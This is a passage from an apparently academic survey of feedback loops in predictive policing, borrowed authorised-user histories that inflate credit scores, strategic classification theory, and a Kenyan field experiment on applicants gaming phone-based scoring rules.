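Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports cannot entirely remove the error, but in the figures reports remove most of it, provided that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes. That assumption is doubtful. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people are more willing to report crimes if they see the police as just and legitimate. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, but residents report 60 in one and 40 in the other, a forecast based on reports will send 60% of patrols to the first district, even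 without any feedback from patrols.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues found that two forecasting methods predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Such under-reporting deprives a district of protection, whereas too many discovered incidents lead to excessive policing.

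### Discounting crimes found where patrols were likely

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose compensates for unequal patrols. Suppose officers go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, and both districts have the crime rate $\lambda$. Officers will discover nine times as many crimes in A. The department therefore discards each discovered incident from A with a probability of 90%, and each one from B with a probability of 10%. The expected number of new records per day is then the same for both:

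$$0.9 \times \lambda \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times \lambda \times 0.9 = 0.09\lambda.$$

In the urn model, the department draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the second ball is the other colour. With rates of 10% and 11%, it then adds balls in the ratio 10 to 11 regardless of the current patrol plan, and B's share converges to 52.4%. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to answers from people who were less likely to be sampled. Incidents reported by residents don't need this correction, so the department must know which records came from residents and which from officers.

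The same filter works on PredPol's inputs without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, the forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the true ratio. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

To use the correction, a department would have to know how likely a patrol was in each district. Every district would also need some chance of a patrol, because no weighting can account for crimes in a place that officers never visit. The most demanding requirement is that officers find the same fraction of crimes in every district. If they stop and search more people in A, they will discover more crimes per visit there, and the corrected forecast will converge to the ratio of discoveries instead of the ratio of crimes. Ensign and colleagues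 concede that their solution might fail if discovery and reporting rates do not follow the true crime rates.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug-crime records. Such records are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of crimes, but a large public health survey covers drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics and applied the survey's rates of drug use to it to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

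Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

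The algorithm reproduced a pattern that earlier policing had left in the data. Feedback played no part in that result, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. A second simulation added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers. The predicted rate in targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

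Critics replied that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum responds in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG. She says that the survey made drug crime the one case she and Isaac could check, and that research finds most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. She adds that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. This is true, but the result does depend on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, points out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had given to police. The Oakland work is good evidence of what the algorithm does with unrepresentative records, but much weaker evidence about burglary forecasts based on calls from victims.

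### The Los Angeles field experiment

A randomised trial tested those burglary forecasts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the effects on crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later examined arrests in the trial. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the original trial.

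Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the other days. Officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made the selection. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division were about the same, or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but opportunities for arrest also roughly doubled because those boxes had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in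 the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is the only field evidence discussed here, and it counts against the fear that an algorithm must make arrests more discriminatory than they already are. Brantingham and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation: when the inputs are reports from victims, any loop leads officers back to places where people have asked for help. Successful patrols may even weaken the loop, because a burglary that they deter never enters the records. The urn model leaves out deterrence because it holds crime rates constant.

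Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not show whether the arrests on both kinds of day were biased. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Semsar and colleagues object that the analysis did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the system. The trial's design also makes any such long-term shift hard to detect. Incidents recorded on an algorithm day were available to the analyst the next morning, and those recorded on an analyst day were available to the algorithm, so a distortion that built up in the shared records would have affected both sets of maps.

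It is also uncertain whether the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues reported that crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, however, describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

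### The same loop without PredPol

Long before PredPol, police analysts were sending officers to clusters of recent crime, a practice called hot spots policing. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a simulation based on 207,447 recorded crimes in Baltimore. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of noticing a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. In four of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The forecasts then ran for 300 days, using the crimes that officers noticed or residents reported.

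Patrols became more concentrated under both approaches. PredPol had the highest average share of crimes detected in seven of the eight scenarios, and the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' shares of police in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. But their results are mixed here, since a hot spots method that used only the last month's records had the fastest-growing racial gap in police share in five scenarios. In some scenarios the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

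The simulation assumes that Baltimore's crime records are complete and accurate, so it cannot measure bias already in them. It does show that replacing the algorithm with an analyst's map of recent crimes would not remove the feedback loop. A comparison of the two methods, like the one in Los Angeles, could therefore show no difference even if both produce the loop.

### Forecasts in use and the EU's prohibition

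Police forces still use such forecasts. *Automated Racism*, a report that Amnesty International UK published in February 2025, found that at least 33 British forces had used predictive systems, and that 32 of those forces had used geographic ones. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* that researchers at the University of South Florida began a pilot with Sarasota police in February 2026 to forecast crime and help place patrols in real time. Neither report shows how much of the tools' data comes from crimes that officers discovered themselves. According to The Markup, independent studies are scarce because vendors have not released their raw data.

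Other systems make predictions about people. US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and tell local police which drivers may be worth stopping, according to a 404 Media report cited in a September 2026 Techdirt post tagged *predictive policing*.

The European Union's AI Act restricts predictions about people but not place-based forecasts. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence, based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* stress that the prohibition applies only if all of these conditions hold at once. The law firm Wiggin cites one of the Guidelines' examples, a system that predicts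 criminal behaviour only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

The prohibition does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to the crime. Systems that assess a person's risk of offending using more than profiling are legal but "high-risk", which brings further duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists other exclusions, including forecasts of crime in particular areas of a city, if they do not profile individuals. A patrol forecast like PredPol's is therefore not prohibited, regardless of how its records were produced. The Guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

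### A readable rule and unreadable records

PredPol's rule fits on one line and plainly uses no information about race. The company has argued that this removes the risk of civil rights violations. In the Oakland simulation, the same rule still targeted Black residents at twice the rate of white residents, so inspecting the list of features would have given false reassurance.

Publication also allowed Lum and Isaac to run the algorithm on data of their choice. A careful reader of the formula could notice that it treats every incident alike, whether a resident reported it or an officer found it. But the danger of a runaway loop is much greater for drug offences that patrols discover than for burglaries that victims report. To tell the two situations apart, anyone inspecting the algorithm has to know how each record was created.

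Checking the forecasts against newly discovered crimes does not help much either. Once the urn sends every patrol to B, the patrols discover crimes only in B and the forecasts stay the same, like a lender's model that retraining no longer changes. The department needs evidence that does not depend on where it patrols, such as a survey of victims. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes auditing the records themselves by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An auditor can use an unusual pattern to decide where to look, but not to work out how many crimes are missing.

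A department could also send some patrols to districts chosen at random and estimate discovery rates from those visits alone. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose between the two districts by a fair coin toss would learn their rates correctly. Large differences would soon show up, but distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% would take about 15,000 random visits to each district, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

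## Credit scores raised by borrowed account histories

Loan applicants often try to raise their credit scores, whereas nobody in the patrol examples was trying to change the forecast. One quick way to raise a score is to borrow part of somebody else's credit history.

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay. According to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, tens of thousands of American firms voluntarily report their customers' borrowing and repayments every month, mostly to three agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). These records cover about nine in ten adults. Companies such as FICO use them to train models to predict who will fall seriously behind on a debt, and lenders use the resulting scores to reduce bad loans.

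A cardholder can name another person as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The account then appears on both people's credit records with its full history, even if the user joined recently. If a mother has paid her card on time for 15 years and adds her 20-year-old son to it, his record may then include those 15 years of payments.

The practice grew out of a rule against discrimination. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, explains that women had complained of being unable to get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report accounts for spouses who are authorised users, and to consider those accounts when the spouses apply for credit. But lenders generally report every authorised user without saying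 which are spouses, so a scoring model can't distinguish a spouse from a child or a stranger. FICO traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own.

In 2007 companies began selling this advantage. A customer pays a fee, part of which goes to a cardholder with a good record, and becomes an authorised user on that cardholder's account without receiving a card or an account number. This practice, called piggybacking, is a clear case of gaming. Many families make a similar arrangement without intending to game the score. A parent may only want a child to have a card for emergencies, but the child's score can still rise. Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?* recommends becoming an authorised user as a possible first step towards getting a card of one's own.

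### Who gains, and by how much

Avery and his co-authors had no access to a commercial scoring formula, so they used a model that Federal Reserve staff built by imitating industry methods. The model predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 months. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, so its points can't be compared directly with FICO points. The sample contained 232,467 people with credit records from June 2003, and 35% of them were authorised users on at least one account. The share was 39.5% among white people and 19.9% among Black people.

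The accounts made little difference to most authorised users' scores. Removing them from a person's record changed the score by 0.49 points on average, and the median change was zero. Most of these people had long records of their own. The accounts added about 5 points to the scores of people who had at most two accounts of their own, or whose oldest account was less than two years old.

The researchers then simulated piggybacking by adding a nearly ideal account to everyone's record. It dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

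| Accounts of their own | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| More than 10 | 53.7 | 3.5 |

People with less than two years of credit history gained even more, 22.4 points on average. Lenders sort borrowers into bands, with subprime the riskiest, then near-prime, then prime. The extra account moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers into near-prime and more than a third of near-prime borrowers into prime. It helped people with a bad record much less, moving only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies into near-prime. These gains are close to an upper limit, because a real rented account would usually be less impressive and could lower the score if its owner stopped paying.

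An obvious remedy is to ignore authorised-user accounts altogether. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt the model without them, the scores of authorised users fell by only 0.30 points on average. Accuracy also fell slightly. They measured it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$\text{KS} = \max_s \big|F_{\text{bad}}(s) - F_{\text{good}}(s)\big|,$$

where $F_{\text{bad}}(s)$ is the percentage of bad borrowers who score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{good}}(s)$ is the same for good borrowers. A higher value means that some cutoff separates the two groups better. Dropping the accounts reduced it from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger among people with few accounts or short histories, for whom the model has little else to go on.

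So these accounts carry some information about whether the authorised user will repay. Avery and his co-authors suggest that the cardholder may support the user financially, or that the user may manage the household's money. But the records date from 2003 and 2004, before the rental companies appeared, so they cannot show how well the accounts would predict repayment once strangers were paying to be added to them.

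### Higher delinquency at the same score

Money (2026), a personal finance site, describes a study of 16 years of credit records by researchers from Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Young adults who were authorised users on a relative's card had scores about 30 points higher than others their age, despite having no credit activity of their own. The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. About 16% of 21-year-olds are now authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

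With their higher scores, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimate that a credit score 30 points higher saves about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

The researchers also compared authorised users with people who had started with the same score but had earned it themselves. If borrowed histories deserved the weight they get in the score, the two groups would fall behind equally often. But authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind, or 5 to 8 more people in every 1,000. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Money gives no baseline rate, so the relative size of these increases is hard to judge. The researchers conclude that borrowed histories "systematically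 inflate credit scores relative to true credit quality".

The authorised users' scores fell to a more accurate level after a few years, but by then many of them had their loans. *Born to be Subprime*, by Bach, Campa and colleagues, found a longer-lasting advantage. In its analysis, a credit history inherited from parents raises a young person's first score, and first scores are very persistent and continue to affect who has a mortgage or a credit card.

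The finding of inflated scores is compatible with the Federal Reserve study, in which the accounts improved prediction, because a feature can be informative and still be given too much weight. Suppose a borrowed account adds 30 points to a person's score, but the lower risk of people with such accounts justifies only 10. A model that counts the account in full then scores them 20 points too high, and one that leaves it out scores them 10 points too low. A smaller weight would be better than either. Avery and his co-authors mention that these accounts could be treated separately, but they did not test this.

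### FICO's countermeasure

FICO chose something like this middle course. According to the Federal Reserve study, it revised its model to put less weight on authorised-user accounts, whereas its competitor VantageScore excluded them. Duque-Ribeiro says in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that FICO redesigned its FICO 8 model to protect scores and lenders from rented accounts. He was a vice-president of FICO, which sells the scores, and his post describes neither the method nor any test of it, so the protection is the company's own claim. The Rice and Wisconsin results don't settle whether the claim is true, because they concern relatives, and Duque-Ribeiro treats adding a spouse or child as normal use.

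His post mainly discusses a court case in which the Federal Trade Commission sued RCA Credit Services after it told customers that piggybacking would invariably lift their FICO scores into the 700s. A FICO scientist testified that, in FICO's simulations, adding clean accounts to low-scoring records rarely raised scores that much within a short time. The court ruled against RCA. The testimony is consistent with the Federal Reserve's simulation, in which an added account moved 46.8% of subprime borrowers with very few accounts up one band to near-prime, but only 3.6% to prime. RCA's promise was false, but piggybacking could still considerably raise the score of a customer with few accounts.

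### The lender's move and the applicant's reply

Even after a lender blocks one trick, applicants still respond to whatever rule it uses. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this as a game. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

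In the lending version, the lender moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which gives $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. An applicant with features $x$ sees the rule and can change those features to $y$ at a cost of $c(x, y)$. The applicant's best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x, y).$$

Approval is worth 2 more than refusal. A rejected applicant will therefore look for the cheapest change that leads to approval, and make it if it costs less than 2. The lender anticipates this and chooses the rule that maximises

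$$\Pr\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct decision for the applicant's original features.

Suppose, with invented figures, that applicants are good risks if their score without any borrowed history is at least 680. Raising a score costs 0.065 per point. To get a loan, applicants will pay 1.95 for 30 extra points but not 2.015 for 31. If the lender sets the cutoff at 680, everyone with an original score of 650 or more gets a loan. The lender does best by raising the cutoff to 710, which is worth reaching only for applicants who start at 680 or above, so it approves exactly the good risks.

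Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently from examples if the cost function is separable, which means that it has the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

The example fits this form, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ both equal to 0.065 times the score. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified the reviews more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. This result is encouraging, but most loan applicants differ from spammers, who have a strong incentive to study the filter.

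### Good applicants with no card to borrow

The cutoff of 710 gives the lender perfect accuracy in the example, but it makes some applicants worse off. Applicants with scores from 680 to 709, who needed no effort to get a loan when the cutoff was 680, now have to raise their scores. Someone at 690 has to gain 20 points, at a cost of 1.3, and gets no loan if their family has no suitable card.

The game assumes that everyone faces the same costs and responds in the best possible way. Neither assumption describes credit applicants well. In the Federal Reserve simulation, gains ranged from 3.5 to 19.4 points depending on how many accounts people already had, so no single increase in the cutoff could correct for all of them. Family help also varies. *Young Borrowers' Usage of Cosigned Credit Cards and Long Run Outcomes* (Case, 2022) notes that not all young people can have a parent cosign a card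 and share liability for it, which may make access to credit unequal.

Suppose 100 applicants with credit scores of 660 are bad risks, and 100 with scores of 690 are good risks. Only half of each group can borrow an account history that adds 30 points to their score.

| Cutoff | Bad risks approved | Good risks refused |
|---|---|---|
| 680, nobody borrows a history | 0 | 0 |
| 680, half do when it helps | 50 | 0 |
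| 710, half do when it helps | 0 | 50 |

Raising the cutoff replaces bad loans with refusals of people who would have repaid. If a fraction $p$ of each group can borrow a history, the lower cutoff leads to $100p$ mistakes and the higher one to $100(1-p)$. At $p = 0.16$, the share of 21-year-olds who are authorised users, raising the cutoff increases the number of mistakes from 16 to 84. A lender would still prefer the higher cutoff if a bad loan cost it more than 5.25 times the profit on a good one.

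The same arithmetic applies to applicants who could borrow a history but don't, perhaps because they have never heard of the practice or think it dishonest. A lender that sets its cutoff by assuming that all applicants are fully rational will refuse these people along with those who have no one to ask.

Some of these applicants may already have deserved a higher score. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, written for the Minneapolis Fed, Horwich (2026) describes research suggesting that credit scores understate the risk of delinquency for some groups but disadvantage people with perfect repayment. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it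 handled poor data better. If scores were more accurate for people with thin records, a borrowed account would probably add less to their scores.

In the example, the lender could avoid both kinds of mistake by keeping the cutoff at 680 and ignoring borrowed accounts. Real lenders have less freedom to do this because Regulation B requires them to consider a spouse's account, and they may be unable to tell which borrowed accounts are a spouse's. Ignoring borrowed accounts would also deprive them of information about the people whose records contain the least.

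### Distinguishing gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the applicant's original features, so their model treats every change as gaming. Suppose an applicant at 660 pays off old debts and really becomes as safe as someone at 690. Approving this applicant still counts as a mistake in the model, and the lender's cutoff of 710 excludes them, even though a lender should want people to make such changes.

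An improvement is a change that makes repayment more likely. Whether a change does this is a question about causes, and a lender's ordinary records do not answer it. The records give only the repayment rate of people who already have an authorised-user account. Like the hospital deciding whom to send home, the lender needs a prediction under intervention, in this case the rate if someone added such an account to the records of people without one. With "do" marking the intervention, the two rates are

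$$P(\text{repay} \mid \text{account}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{repay} \mid do(\text{add account})).$$

Authorised users may repay at a high rate only because they tend to come from families that can help them in an emergency. In that case, a stranger who rents an account gets the higher score without having such a family to help with repayment.

John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt generalized this argument in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They proved that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. A lender with a reliable way to design such rules could therefore use it to discover which features cause repayment. Better prediction from existing records is not enough to design them, because a feature can predict repayment well without affecting it.

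This distinction is hard to apply to authorised users. A customer who rents an account and never sees the card learns nothing about managing credit, but a teenager who uses a parent's card and discusses the bill each month may become a more reliable borrower. The higher score can also make repayment easier by bringing a lower interest rate and smaller payments. The Rice and Wisconsin comparison does not rule out some real improvement. Suppose becoming an authorised user makes a young person as reliable as someone who scored 10 points higher, but raises the young person's score by 30 points. That person has improved but will still fall behind on payments more often than others with the same score. To measure the improvement, researchers would need to compare similar young people who did and did not become authorised users for reasons unrelated to their families' finances.

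### An interpretable score that people still game

Credit scoring also shows that an interpretable model can be gamed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton observed that FICO used logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, but that applicants can change several of the inputs at will. For instance, a cardholder who asks for a higher credit limit and spends no more than before lowers the ratio of debt to available credit, with no change in the ability to repay.

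If anything, an understandable rule is easier to game, and lenders often cite this as a reason for secrecy. Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. The piggybacking companies did not need FICO's weights, because it was enough to know that old accounts with punctual payments raise a score, which credit bureaus tell consumers themselves. Researchers in Kenya used a phone-based score to study how much accuracy a lender loses by revealing more than this.

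An inspector could have found this weakness and predicted the trade in account histories before it began. The model's weights show that a long account history raises the score, but the inspector would also have needed to know that lenders report an authorised user's account with its entire past and that a cardholder can add a stranger. In 2007, the year the companies appeared, the ratings agency Fitch examined mortgages that had defaulted. Avery and his co-authors recount that Fitch found authorised-user accounts on the records of borrowers with high FICO scores and took them as evidence that lenders had not checked those borrowers carefully enough.

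## A phone-based scoring experiment in Kenya

When a lender tells applicants exactly how its model scores them, the loss of accuracy depends on how hard applicants find it to change the features the model uses. The theory of strategic classification therefore gives no figure for the loss. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty in a field experiment in Nairobi, then measured how much accuracy fell when people could see the scoring rule.

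They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants from records of their phone use. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Lenders commonly keep their scoring rules secret, but Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

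The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of texts they sent and their average battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they predicted characteristics other than creditworthiness, including monthly income and whether a person scored above the median on a reasoning test. They paid participants according to these predictions.

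In control weeks, payment did not depend on phone use, so the app recorded ordinary behaviour. In other weeks it offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the app's complete formula and a calculator showing how much each change in behaviour would earn them.

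The researchers used the payments for single behaviours to estimate the cost of faking each one. In Hennessy and Goodhart's simple model, a person inflates a feature by the reward per unit divided by the cost. The researchers chose the reward and observed the change in behaviour, so they could solve for the cost. For example, if people receive 11 more calls than usual in a week when each call earns 12 cents, the cost is 12/11, or about 1.1, which is close to the researchers' estimate for incoming calls. The last column of the table shows the response that each estimate implies.

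| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions per week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. For example, in a direct comparison with control weeks, each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25, with a standard error of 16.

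People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could do so twice as easily as one at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier on average, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation.

Nobody could have used the ordinary records, or the weights of a model trained on them, to learn how hard each feature is to fake. Two features can predict income equally well when nobody has a reason to change them, even if one is much easier to fake. Battery level was among the best single predictors in the data, and anyone can raise it by plugging in the phone more often.

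### Putting less weight on cheap features

If everybody gamed a linear rule by the same amount, the designer could subtract a constant from every score and lose no accuracy. The damage comes from differences between people, because a high score may then belong to a high earner or to someone who is good at sending texts. The manipulation-robust estimator looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded to it:

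$$(\hat\alpha, \hat\beta) = \arg\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i - \alpha - \beta^{\top}(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct score for person $i$, $x_i$ is that person's ordinary behaviour, and $C_i$ is a matrix of the person's costs. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is how far the person will change each behaviour if the rule has weights $\beta$. An ordinary regression omits this term. In the terms of performative prediction, the experiment estimates a distribution map, which the estimator uses to search for the performative optimum without deploying every candidate rule.

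A two-feature example shows the effect, using true weights from a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues and invented costs. Suppose the correct score is 1.4 times a person's texts plus their calls, both measured in standard deviations from the average and unrelated to each other. Half the people never game the score. For the other half, the cost of gaming is 0.5 for texts and 4 for calls.

Ordinary regression finds the true weights and makes no errors on the old records. Once people see the rule, the gamers raise their texts by 1.4/0.5 = 2.8, which adds 3.92 to their scores. They also raise their calls by 0.25, which adds 0.25. Half the scores are then 4.17 too high.

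| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Constant | Average squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.69 |
| Same weights, average inflation subtracted | 1.40 | 1.00 | −2.09 | 4.35 |
| Texts left out | 0 | 0.97 | −0.12 | 1.97 |
| Robust | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.55 | 0.85 |

Subtracting the average inflation from every score removes only half the error, because gamers' scores remain too high and everyone else's become too low. Leaving texts out removes the gaming but also discards the better predictor. The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by about half and the weight on calls by about an eighth. It is less accurate than ordinary regression on the old records, so a developer who compared the two on those records would wrongly choose ordinary regression.

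Common remedies can make the problem worse. LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights, drops the weakest predictors first. In this example, it would drop calls and keep texts, the feature that people can easily fake. Retraining can also fail. In Björkegren and colleagues' three-feature simulation, it kept switching between a high and a low weight on the feature that was easiest to fake. After 1,000 rounds, the retrained rules looked accurate on the data used to fit them, but their squared error in use was still above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

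### What disclosure cost

In the last stage of the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues compared LASSO rules with robust rules. Each rule used at most three features so that participants could read it on a small screen. The LASSO rule for income paid people for making calls and receiving texts, and deducted money for texts sent. The robust rule dropped texts received and reduced the deduction per text sent from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents. It kept most of the reward for calls, which were harder to fake, and added a small deduction for evening texts.

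They measured performance by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between what a person was paid and what the person should have been paid given their true characteristics. These are the results for all the prediction targets together:

| Rule | RMSE, formula hidden | RMSE, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

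Disclosure raised the error of the LASSO rules by 23%. If a designer disclosed the formula and also switched to a robust rule, the error would rise from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%. Both increases are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the second increase at about 8%. The robust rules' advantage under disclosure was statistically significant for all targets together ($p = 0.021$) but not for income alone.

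A later check casts more doubt on how much accuracy is lost through disclosure than on the advantage of robust rules. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison without participants whom the app had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. The robust rules were still more accurate under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68 for the LASSO rules. But the LASSO rules now had a larger error when hidden ($5.12) than when disclosed. The estimate for the hidden rules is too noisy (standard error $0.45) to show that disclosure helps, but the result does suggest that the 23% is a rough figure.

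The choice of targets may also have made disclosure look more harmful than it usually is. The researchers preferred targets for which the LASSO and robust rules differed substantially, and acknowledge that this tends to favour targets that are sensitive to manipulation.

Phone use predicted income and reasoning scores weakly, explaining only about 3% of the variation, which the researchers attribute to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have increased the error by less than 2%. Disclosing the LASSO rule for income raised its error by 3.5%, from $3.55 to $3.68, so the disclosed rule was probably no better than a flat payment. A lender with a more accurate model has more to lose from gaming, but its model may also rely on features that are harder to change.

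The experiment also does not show how many bad loans a lender would make. Participants who gamed the app received a payment about the size of a typical digital loan but never had to repay it. Real borrowers have longer than a week to learn a rule and can share what they learn.

Experiments to measure how easily people can manipulate each feature are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. Simulated rules based on the guesses still captured much of the improvement for income, but they did not help for reasoning scores. Rough estimates may be enough to steer a designer away from the features that are easiest to manipulate. The full model overestimated the LASSO rules' average error under disclosure, predicting $7.78 when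 the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was much closer.

### Secrecy and the duty to explain

Secrecy worked in the experiment because people guessed badly. When participants knew only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the formula rewarded. When they saw the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction. There is also an economic argument that vagueness about the weights can reduce gaming even among people who know which features matter, because those who dislike risk will put less effort into changes that may not be rewarded.

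But the researchers could keep the formula secret in a way that a commercial lender can't. They never gave anyone a hidden version of a challenge after that person had seen the formula for the same target. A lender's secret rule may fail without warning when someone works it out, as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did. The fair comparison for a lender is between a disclosed rule and one that is likely to leak, and it is more favourable to disclosure than the 23% suggests.

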